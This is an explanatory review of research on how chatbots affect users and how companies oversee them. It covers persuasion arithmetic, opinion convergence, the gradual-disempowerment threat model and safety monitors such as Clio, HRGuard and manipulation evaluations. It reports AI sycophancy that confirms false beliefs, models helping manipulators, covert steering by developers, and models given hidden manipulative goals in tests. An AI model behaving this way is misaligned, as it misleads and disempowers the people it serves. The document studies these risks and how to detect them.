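The result may also reflect reduced attention more than lost skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 28 years, but long enough to get used to a machine that points things out. A doctor who has become less vigilant could probably recover quickly after being told about the problem, while one who has forgotten how to do the work would need retraining. Scientific American describes accountants who had lost the skill itself, and could no longer do several routine tasks when an automated system they had used for more than a decade was taken away. That system did not use AI, so this kind of skill loss is older than chatbots.

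### When the trade is worth it

Few people regret that calculators have made them slower at long division, because a calculator is nearly always available and almost never wrong, and most adults don't need long division for anything else. Relying on AI is similarly worthwhile when these conditions hold. It is less worthwhile when the AI makes mistakes that only a skilled person would notice, or when people need the skill to learn others, as with school algebra.

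The colonoscopy figures show how the balance depends on availability. If doctors use AI in a share p of examinations, then:

change in detection = p × (gain with AI) − (1 − p) × (loss without AI)

Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If detection without AI falls by 6 points, patients benefit on average once doctors use AI in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. However, the doctors in those trials may already have become less careful on days without AI, which would inflate the measured gain. If they had lost the full 6 points, the true gain would be only 2.1 points, and doctors would have to use AI in more than about 74 per cent of examinations for patients to benefit on average. Patients at a clinic that always uses AI would benefit in both cases, but those at a clinic that uses it on alternate days might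 not.

To show that using AI harms competence, researchers would need to test people without AI weeks or months later and compare them with a group randomly assigned to go without it. They should also test people with AI on problems it gets wrong, since most people will work with AI. For people who use chatbots for company, the useful measurements are time spent with other people, loneliness over many months and how well they cope when the chatbot is unavailable, again compared with people who don't have one.

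The skills in the opening case are harder to test than fractions or code. A researcher could have an assistant write difficult messages to relatives for half of a group for six months, then ask everyone in the group to write one alone and have the relatives judge the results. None of these experiments has tried anything like this.

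## How small individual shifts add up across a population

Most of the average effects in these experiments are too small for any one user to notice. But more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and a shift that hardly matters to one person can matter a great deal across all of them. The total is a product of four numbers:

people whose view changes = users × share who encounter the influence × effect on those who do × share of the effect that lasts

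Take an electorate of 100 million people who all use the same assistant, and suppose that its developer secretly steers it as in the eight-week experiment on basic income. There, the steering raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, and support moved by 1 point on average across the whole group. That implies about 2 points among the people it reached. The share that lasts is 1, because the researchers measured opinions as the steering ended:

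100,000,000 × 0.51 × 0.0196 × 1 ≈ 1,000,000

A million votes would decide many national elections. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the same calculation gives anything from 1.6 million votes lost to 3.7 million gained, including no change. Multiplying by a large population doesn't reduce this uncertainty. The experiment's finer measure of attitudes did detect an effect, though only barely, so no change is not the best guess either.

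A million votes is probably too high an estimate for a campaign with a single goal. The assistant in the experiment argued against each person's own view, whereas a developer that wanted basic income to pass would argue for it with everyone. People who already supported it would vote for it anyway, so if they made up half of the electorate, the gain would be nearer 500,000 votes.

Some elections are decided by far fewer votes. Naaman told Science News that to flip one, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That is roughly 0.3 per cent of the state's seven million or so voters. However, opinions of candidates are harder to change than opinions of basic income.

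The same arithmetic applies to rare but serious cases, which an average can hide. Sharma and colleagues rated 0.076 per cent of conversations with Claude as having severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. This figure counts conversations rather than people, and the rating measures potential rather than actual harm. Even so, severe distortion in a small share of conversations would be a different problem from a slight shift in everyone's opinions.

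### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in 1992. A person must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments on chatbots measure only acceptance, because they pay people to have the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* adds the cost of getting people to receive the message at all:

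cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ chance that reaching them changes their view

To estimate the first number for chatbots, the researchers bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to one. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations. A second advert offered $1 for taking part, and the third option was a paid survey panel, Prolific. For ordinary campaigning, they used the price of YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip.

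| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid invitation | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The finding that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than video adverts depends almost entirely on one assumption. In the researchers' experiment, a video and a chatbot each moved opinion by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. To allow for inattentive viewers in the real world, the researchers then cut the video's effect by 99 per cent, the most pessimistic of 12 experts' estimates, but did not reduce the chatbot's. The median expert thought that 14 per cent of the video's effect would remain. At that rate, an advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the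 chatbots.

The number of people willing to listen to chatbots is also limited. Of 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer, 73 (fewer than 1%) exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot. The researchers estimate that showing the offer to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, and that Prolific's entire American membership would yield 5,500.

A company that already runs a popular assistant doesn't have to pay to reach an audience, but covert attempts to steer opinion on basic income still fell short at both steps.

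### Why a shared cause matters

People influence each other's opinions all the time, and across a population much of this cancels out. Suppose that each of 100 million voters has a friend who makes them 1 percentage point more likely to vote for one side, and that the friends pick sides independently, at random. The pushes in each direction nearly balance, and the typical net effect is:

0.01 × √100,000,000 = 100 votes

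If one assistant pushes every voter equally in the same direction, the net effect is a million votes. No individual can tell from their own experience whether other voters are being pushed the same way.

Advice works in a similar way. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who consult several AIs, explains that averaging independent opinions brings an estimate closer to the truth because random errors offset one another. How much this helps depends on r, the correlation between the advisers' errors. For n equally good advisers:

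typical error of the average = typical error of one adviser × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

When 100 advisers make unrelated errors, the typical error of their average is a tenth of one adviser's. It rises to 46 per cent of one adviser's if the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.2, and to 88 per cent if r is 0.77. At 0.77, the other 99 advisers reduce the error very little.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro compares with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because forecasters can make the same errors without influencing each other. For example, two forecasters who answer 50 per cent to every question will have identical errors. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models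 overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Spiro also checked whether these errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers, though ordinary users may have more.

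### Whether AI makes people more alike

The clearest evidence of convergence comes from what models write by themselves. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared the human essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays that five models wrote on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up essential hygiene but giving up the pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued this, and others discussed subjects such as religious ritual and the history of advertising. The gap would probably be smaller with ordinary writers, because a newspaper that runs a debate has reason to invite people who disagree.

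People often leave a model's text unedited. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British adults wrote a paragraph on a political issue, then revised an AI version until it reflected their opinion. They changed the AI's text only 23 per cent of the time, and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. On 22 of 29 attributes, such as how confident the writer seemed, the AI-assisted paragraphs were more alike than the ones people wrote themselves. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT never shifted an attribute significantly in opposite directions.

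*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who relied heavily on AI were nearly 70 per cent more likely to stay neutral. The researchers randomly assigned access to the AI but not how much people used it, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

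Röttger and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI made writers seem more extreme. A likely reason is that the researchers gave the model the writer's position, or at least a rating of it. Models tend to hedge when given only a question, as Kim and colleagues also found, but tend to state the user's position more forcefully when given it.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021. The models' revisions shifted the essays' meaning in the same direction, whereas human revisions had shifted it in varied directions. One student had argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model told to correct only the grammar reversed the claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

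The evidence so far concerns texts, and people who write similar texts may not think alike. The best evidence about opinions comes from the autocomplete experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, described earlier, but the researchers had built a slant into the suggestions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and models with deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss policy together. The polls had brought the average Democrat and Republican closer together, but there was no evidence that the conversations did.

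Some evidence also points against convergence. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that a standard chatbot barely changed people's opinions compared with reading fixed statements, while the chatbot's stated position moved a long way towards the user's. A model that adopts each user's view doesn't spread a single view, although it may leave each person more entrenched.

Convergence could in principle reinforce itself, because models learn from text that people write with the help of models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) simulated such a loop, and the diversity of views fell until the group ended up at one extreme or the other. Language models also played the people, so the result illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it happens.

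### From shifted opinions to lost control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. The argument has five main steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
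2. As AI becomes better and cheaper at that work, companies and governments that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. Some oil-rich states already depend little on taxing their citizens and are less answerable to them.
4. The problem spreads from one system to another. Companies can use profits from AI to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did with theirs.
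5. Eventually people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and perhaps cannot even meet their basic needs.

Conversation matters most for culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief system that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit weakens once AI systems can also create and spread ideas. People might also get their news, advice and companionship from the same systems, which would make a harmful trend harder to recognise.

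Sharma and colleagues suggest that distorted decisions can compound within one person's life, much as people can "lose themselves" for decades in a relationship. The researchers could read only single conversations, so they could not tell whether this happens. They also suggest that people who use AI at work will probably compete with people who don't before AI replaces either group. If the AI users win because they are faster, but what they produce reflects their values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still nominally do it.

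The evidence gets thinner at each stage between a conversation and a catastrophe:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A conversation changes someone's view | Many randomised experiments |
| Some of the change lasts | Follow-ups of up to ten months, in which most of it faded |
| Different companies' models push the same way | Measured in essays, edits and forecasts |
| Influence on one person builds up | Mixed: reliance grew over four weeks in one trial, but covert steering showed no clear growth over eight |
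| Changed opinions make institutions serve people less | Conjecture, with historical parallels |
| Institutions stop needing people | Conjecture that depends on how much work AI takes over |
| People cannot reverse the change | Conjecture |

Evidence that chatbots are weak persuaders counts against only part of the argument. If AI took over most work, institutions might stop serving people even if no conversation ever changed a vote.

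### Why the shifts might not add up

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. Their expectations can change the outcome, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI could likewise produce a backlash long before the decline arrives.

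This is a good objection to treating the decline as inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that each remedy may weaken another defence. For example, if a state taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Neither side has data on whether resistance would be strong enough to stop the decline.

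Competition between models offers some protection against a deliberate slant by one company, because users can compare its assistant with a rival or switch, and people with the opposite view can build their own. It helps much less against tendencies that all the leading models share, such as the changes Röttger and colleagues found in people's writing, because a user who switches gets much the same thing.

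Opposing arguments also limit the total effect. If both sides in an election use persuasive chatbots and reach similar numbers of people, much of their influence cancels out. Covert steering by an assistant's developer has no organised opponent until someone discovers it, but exposure would harm the developer. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must show up in what a chatbot writes, where outsiders can look for it. Users noticed Grok's crude steering within hours, though a slight slant could go unnoticed for much longer.

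Most people also pay little attention to politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. The people who raise these subjects are probably the most politically engaged, who tend to be the hardest to persuade. This makes AI's effect on elections less worrying, but not the effect of its personal advice.

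Finally, earlier fears about mass persuasion have often proved exaggerated. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and found that contact from campaigns had minimal persuasive effects in American general elections. Adverts also have small effects, and research on microtargeting, which fits political messages to personal data, has found modest ones. Velez and colleagues note that persuasion experiments have long produced larger effects than appear in the real world. These findings are a good reason to doubt predictions that chatbots will swing elections by ten points. They are weaker evidence about an assistant that people consult every day, because a campaign advert or canvasser gets only a few minutes of a voter's attention and doesn't also help with tasks such as writing letters.

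## Oversight by reading conversations

The companies that run chatbots are best placed to find out how daily use affects people, because they hold the transcripts. But people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and few would want an employee to read them. One way around this is to have a language model read the conversations and show staff only totals and descriptions of large groups.

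### How to study chats that nobody reads

*Clio* (2024) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic built for this purpose. It has four steps:

1. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted.
2. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers.
3. A language model writes a name and a short description for each group.
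4. The software arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that staff can move from broad categories to narrow ones.

One run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, a service with 100 million daily conversations could analyse all of them for about $49,000 a day.

Privacy depends on removing personal details along the way. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) prints some of the instructions, which tell the model to leave out names, phone numbers and other identifying details and to answer in at most two sentences. A model may not always follow these instructions, and *CanaryBench* (2026) offers a way to stress-test group summaries for leaks. *Urania* (2025) points out that earlier tools of this kind have no formal guarantee of privacy. Its alternative releases only keywords that several conversations share, which allows a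 provable limit on how much any one conversation can affect the results. But keywords are less informative than descriptions. For example, "toxic" and "friend" could come from a chatbot condemning someone's friend or from a user asking how to help one.

The method could also let outsiders ask questions without receiving transcripts. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), researchers tested their questions on 10,000 chats from a public dataset, and Anthropic then ran the analysis on 249,834 Claude conversations. Anthropic still controls which questions it runs.

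### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues used Clio to look for disempowerment potential in 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious intent, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on several scales. For example, when a user with common symptoms fears a rare disease, the potential to distort reality is "none" if Claude says that many conditions share those symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor, but "severe" if it confirms the user's diagnosis without caveats.

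These are the approximate rates among all 1.5 million conversations:

| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Potential to distort actions was the most common kind at the moderate level and the rarest at the severe level. This may partly reflect the definitions, because a severe rating for actions requires someone to hand over many decisions in different areas of life, which a single conversation will seldom show. The person in the opening case asked about a sister, a friend and a job over several months, probably in separate chats, and each chat might have been rated only moderate.

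The rates also varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up around 40 per cent of all use.

Claude distorted reality most often through sycophantic agreement, followed by false precision about things nobody could know, and rarely by inventing facts. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Most of these conversations escalated as users built on each confirmation. Conversations in which users asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages tended to stay at the same level, with users returning for help with the next decision.

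Checking replies individually would miss some of the patterns. In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked for the same reassurance, sometimes more than 200 times. Claude often pointed out that they were seeking reassurance, and many agreed but kept asking.

The researchers also rated conversations for four circumstances that might make people easier to influence. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to the chatbot appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and treating the chatbot as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential was generally higher where these circumstances were more severe. But the same model rated both the circumstances and the disempowerment potential from the same transcript, so one alarming feature of a conversation may have raised its other ratings.

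Evidence that users had been affected was rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 per cent (about 1 in 5,600), they appeared to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. Few people return to report a regret, so Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound. But they had only a handful of real examples to check these two ratings against, so the figures could also include false positives.

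### Ratings and trends

Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down, which also shares the text with Anthropic. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or accepted a moral judgement that was not their own. But people who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss users who had become convinced of a conspiracy, even if it heard from those who regretted a message.

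These ratings could cause harm if developers trained on them directly. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and helps to steer training. They gave Claude 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the average reply. This preference model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, would therefore have neither fixed the problem nor made it much worse.

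The feedback data also go back further than ordinary conversations, which Anthropic keeps for only a limited time. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025.

The cause is unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase continued for months, and a new model's effect should appear more suddenly. Personal subjects became more common, but the rates also rose within those subjects. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in a chatbot. The people who give feedback may also have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users complain about them, so personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining across generations of its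 models, so it is less likely that Claude simply became more flattering.

### How accurate the ratings are

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5 matched these labels exactly 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The small screening model also discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full analysis would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues say the results give a broad picture and should not be treated as precise estimates.

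Accurate ratings can also miss harm if they measure the wrong thing. In a 2025 study of 4.46 million conversations, Anthropic compared the mood of users' first three messages with that of their last three. Conversations in which people sought advice or company tended to end slightly more positively than they began. But the model rating the messages was instructed to ignore the subject and rate only the emotion expressed, so "I feel such peace thinking about death" would count as positive. A user who had become happily convinced of a delusion would also be rated positively.

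### OpenAI's figures on distress and attachment

OpenAI has published estimates for its own users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures:

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

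For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer calculated that about 560,000 people a week showed signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of heightened attachment.

These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's. Someone who has 30 conversations in a week has 30 chances to be counted, so the share of users showing a sign will usually be higher than the share of conversations. Two of the three signs also describe the user's state rather than the chatbot's behaviour, so a suicidal user is counted even if the chatbot replies well.

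OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a figure of more than 900 million weekly users but does not update the percentages. If the October share still applied, about 1.35 million users a week would show signs of heightened attachment. However, OpenAI has changed its models and detection methods since then. It also warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of something this rare.

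### Why most alerts would be false

The same rarity causes trouble for a company that wants to act on individual conversations. A monitor's recall is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of all other conversations that it flags. How often its alerts are right also depends on prevalence, which is how common the harmful conversations are:

share of alerts that are right = (prevalence × recall) ÷ [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate]

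Suppose a monitor looks for severe potential to distort reality, which occurs in 1 in 1,300 conversations. A batch of 1.3 million contains 1,000 such conversations, and a monitor with 90 per cent recall flags 900 of them. If it also flags 1 per cent of the other 1,299,000, it raises 12,990 false alarms. Only 900 of its 13,890 alerts, or about 6 per cent, are correct.

A service with 100 million conversations a day would get more than a million alerts daily. If each alert took five minutes to check, the company would need about 11,000 full-time reviewers. They would spend most of their time reading private conversations that contained nothing severe, which automated analysis was supposed to avoid.

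Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct alerts far more than catching the last few harmful cases. Perfect recall would raise that share only from 6 to 7 per cent, while a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would raise it to 41 per cent. Another option is to monitor only the kinds of conversation where the problem is common. If 8 per cent of relationship conversations have moderate or severe potential, 89 per cent of the original monitor's alerts on them would be correct. But it would probably raise more false alarms on these conversations than on coding help, because a sensible conversation about a difficult partner resembles a harmful one.

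False alarms can also inflate estimates of how common a problem is. Opus 4.5 rated about 1,140 conversations as having severe potential to distort reality. If it wrongly gave that rating to 0.5 per cent of the 110,233 conversations it read, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations, many of which the researchers had chosen because they looked severe, could not rule this out.

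Analysts can correct for errors if they know how common the errors are:

true prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the monitor flags 1.07 per cent of conversations, and the formula gives the right answer of 1 in 1,300. But an analyst who thought the false-alarm rate was 0.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent would get about 1 in 530.

How accurate an alert must be depends on what it triggers. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. These steps do little harm if the alert is wrong. The company also announced in February that adults would be able to name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. A false alarm there could frighten a relative and embarrass the user, so 6 per cent accuracy would be far too low.

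### Tests that last longer than one reply

Monitoring finds problems only after people have been exposed to them. Developers also test models before release, but most safety tests score one reply to one prompt. That works for an insult or instructions for a weapon, where the text itself is the problem, but it misses behaviour that appears only after several turns. Such tests also tend to use the same prompts for everyone, although a lonely teenager and a confident expert will use a chatbot differently and may get different answers. Scoring the text also does not measure its effect on the reader, since manipulative language can fail to persuade anyone and polite language can make someone more dependent.

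An interactive evaluation runs a whole conversation and, ideally, measures a change in the person, such as a new belief or a worse decision. Live participants provide the best evidence, but they are expensive, and it is hard to justify exposing vulnerable people to a chatbot that may harm them. Simulated users are cheap and can safely play someone in crisis, but they may not react as a person would. A sensible compromise is to run experiments on people to learn which kinds of reply cause harm, then test each new model automatically for those replies.

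Long conversations need their own tests because safeguards can weaken as a conversation continues. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this problem with ChatGPT. The company then built a set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models behaved reliably in more than 95 per cent of these conversations. It has since added simulations of extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for detecting subtle signs of risk that emerge over time.

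These tests improve on testing a single reply because they show what the model writes late in a difficult conversation, but they don't show what happens to the user. OpenAI trains its models to encourage users to spend time with other people if they seem too attached to ChatGPT. In an automated test of conversations about emotional reliance, GPT-5's compliance with the desired behaviour rose from 50 to 97 per cent after an update. That score doesn't measure whether users go on to spend more time with others. The marking is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

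### A running score for manipulation

A monitor can also step in during a conversation. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, built one for users who want help with manipulating another person, for example by isolating a partner from friends or gaining someone's trust in order to ask for money. A language model looks for warning signs at each turn, and software adds up their weights to give a score for that turn. It also keeps a running total:

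new total = 0.85 × old total + score for this turn

The total cannot fall below zero. The monitor intervenes if a single turn scores at least 5, if the total reaches 6, or if it detects one of several especially serious signs. Suppose a user first asks how to move someone to a private app, then how to schedule regular messages to them, and then how to use what they've confided. If each request scores 3, the total goes from 3 to 5.55 to 7.72, and the monitor ends the conversation at the third turn, although no single turn scored 5.

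Tan and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 artificial conversations of five turns each. In half of them the user was a manipulator, and in the other half a possible victim seeking help. Without protection, eight models helped the manipulator in 79 per cent of cases on average. A general instruction to be safe reduced this to 53 per cent. When the monitor checked both the user's requests and the model's replies, the figure was zero.

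It is less clear that the running total caused the benefit. The monitor intervened at about the same times when it used only single-turn scores, usually by the second turn. Most of the benefit probably came from using a checker that could recognize manipulation in relationships. The conversations were also short and quickly became blatantly manipulative, so they were a poor test of slow influence.

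The estimates of harm depended heavily on which model judged the conversations. Across all the unprotected conversations, including those with victims, GPT-4o-mini found harmful help in an average of 41 per cent, a DeepSeek model in 35 per cent and a Qwen model in 9 per cent. All three found much less harm with the monitor in place, but a fourth, smaller model did not.

In the main tests, the researchers told the monitor which users were manipulators. Without that information, it wrongly blocked 5 to 8 per cent of the victims. The problem is worse in real use, because manipulators are unlikely to make up half of the users who ask about manipulation. If 1 in 100 of them were manipulators, and the monitor stopped all of those along with 5 per cent of everyone else, only about one block in six would be right, and the other five would cut off people who might need help.

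HRGuard also checks for harm to a third person, so it would not detect that a user was becoming dependent on the chatbot or losing touch with reality.

### Choosing a reply for its later effects

*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (September 2026) aims to prevent that kind of harm. The paper divides a user's relationship with a chatbot into five stages:

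1. The user treats the chatbot as a tool.
2. The user attributes thoughts and feelings to it.
3. The user changes their own behaviour to suit its apparent social role.
4. Emotional attachment extends into daily life.
5. The chatbot displaces human relationships.

The system estimates the stage from cues in the user's messages, such as loneliness or talk of the chatbot's feelings. It has five kinds of reply to choose from, ranging from encouraging companionship to directing the user towards other people. It allows a reply only if some sequence of later replies would keep the chance of reaching the last stage over the next eight turns below a limit, such as 5 per cent. It checks this under three assumptions about how the user will react. From the allowed replies, it picks the one that leaves open the largest number of safe and useful continuations.

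In simulations of 600 conversations, each 30 turns long, a chatbot that always encouraged companionship brought 99.8 per cent of users to the last stage. Planning two replies ahead reduced this to 2.7 per cent, but a simpler filter that used the conversation history and looked one turn ahead did nearly as well, at 3.3 per cent. Planning had a clear advantage only when the researchers made protective replies less effective. The filter then let 17.8 per cent of users reach the last stage, compared with 2.7 per cent under planning. A company can wait for warning signs if growing attachment is easy to reverse, but has to act before they appear if it is hard to reverse.

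No one yet knows which of these is true of real people. The researchers wrote the rules that the simulated users followed, partly using figures from Moore and colleagues' logs of people who had become delusional. Even in the simulation, the system's best estimate of the user's stage was wrong in 44 per cent of turns. The system can still work because it uses the probability of every stage, but its safety limit is only as good as those probabilities. The simulation also scores encouraging companionship as the most useful reply and directing people elsewhere as the least useful. Many users would rate the replies that way at the time, but might not a year later.

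### What a transcript leaves out

All these methods work from what people type, which rarely shows what they did next or would have done without the chatbot. Most of the analyses also treat each conversation separately. Anthropic's study of support and companionship averaged no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any main category. This prevented a few heavy users from dominating the results, but hardly anyone appeared twice, so the study could not show how a person changed.

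Alerts would be much more accurate if a company followed users over time and waited for three alerts before acting. If a monitor has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a user who has 20 harmless conversations has an 18 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alert, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of setting off three or more. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of severe conversations, a user who has five of them has a 99 per cent chance of setting off at least three alerts. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which is too optimistic, because a novelist writing about a paranoid character could set off the monitor every day.

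Reading conversations for signs of these harms creates a record, linked to a named account, of who seems delusional, dependent or suicidal. That record could harm the user if an employer or an abusive partner obtained it. Deleting the transcripts and keeping only a count of alerts would reduce the risk, but even the count could do harm. Anthropic says that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and that studying each user's conversations together could help it respond to sustained patterns. It would be fair to start with users who agree to take part, although the most dependent or suspicious may be the least likely to agree.

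Even a complete record at one company may cover only part of a person's chatbot use. Sharma and colleagues describe people with grandiose beliefs who told Claude that other chatbots had confirmed them, and people who moved a beloved AI character between services to keep it alive. If someone has three severe conversations on one service and two on another, the second company will probably never see three alerts. The researchers have published their prompts so that other companies can measure the same patterns, which would help compare chatbots. But connecting one person's conversations across services would require companies to share information about their users' very private conversations.

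## Oversight by experiment

Even if companies could combine every transcript, they would not know what each user would have believed or done without the chatbot. A comparison group is the best substitute for that knowledge. For example, if people with a new memory feature become lonelier over the winter, companies can compare them with a randomly chosen group without the feature to see whether the feature or the season is the more likely cause.

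Researchers can set up such a comparison by testing a model on volunteers before release, by withholding a feature from some real users, or by building their own chatbot platform.

### Testing a model on people before release

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, and reported some of the results in the document that accompanied the model's release. The nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Each session had four steps:

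1. The participant gives an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as which of two invented food supplements they prefer.
2. Software randomly assigns them to one of three groups. One talks to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another talks to a model with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. The third reads one-sided flip cards.
3. The participant reads the cards or exchanges at least five messages with the model.
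4. They give their view again and decide whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to try the supplement.

Because the flip cards were also one-sided, the comparison measures what a conversation adds to slanted reading material.

The study measures separately how often the model tries to manipulate people and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. Another language model searched the public policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the model that had only a hidden goal. But on public policy, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

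Some tactics may backfire. People changed less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that maligned other groups. These correlations may not be causal, since a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. Still, they suggest that a company can't estimate a model's influence by counting manipulative phrases. The success measure is imperfect too, because it includes people whom the model persuaded by fair means.

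Compared with the flip cards, the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Results from India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. A company that tests its model on one subject in one country therefore can't assume that the results apply to other subjects or countries.

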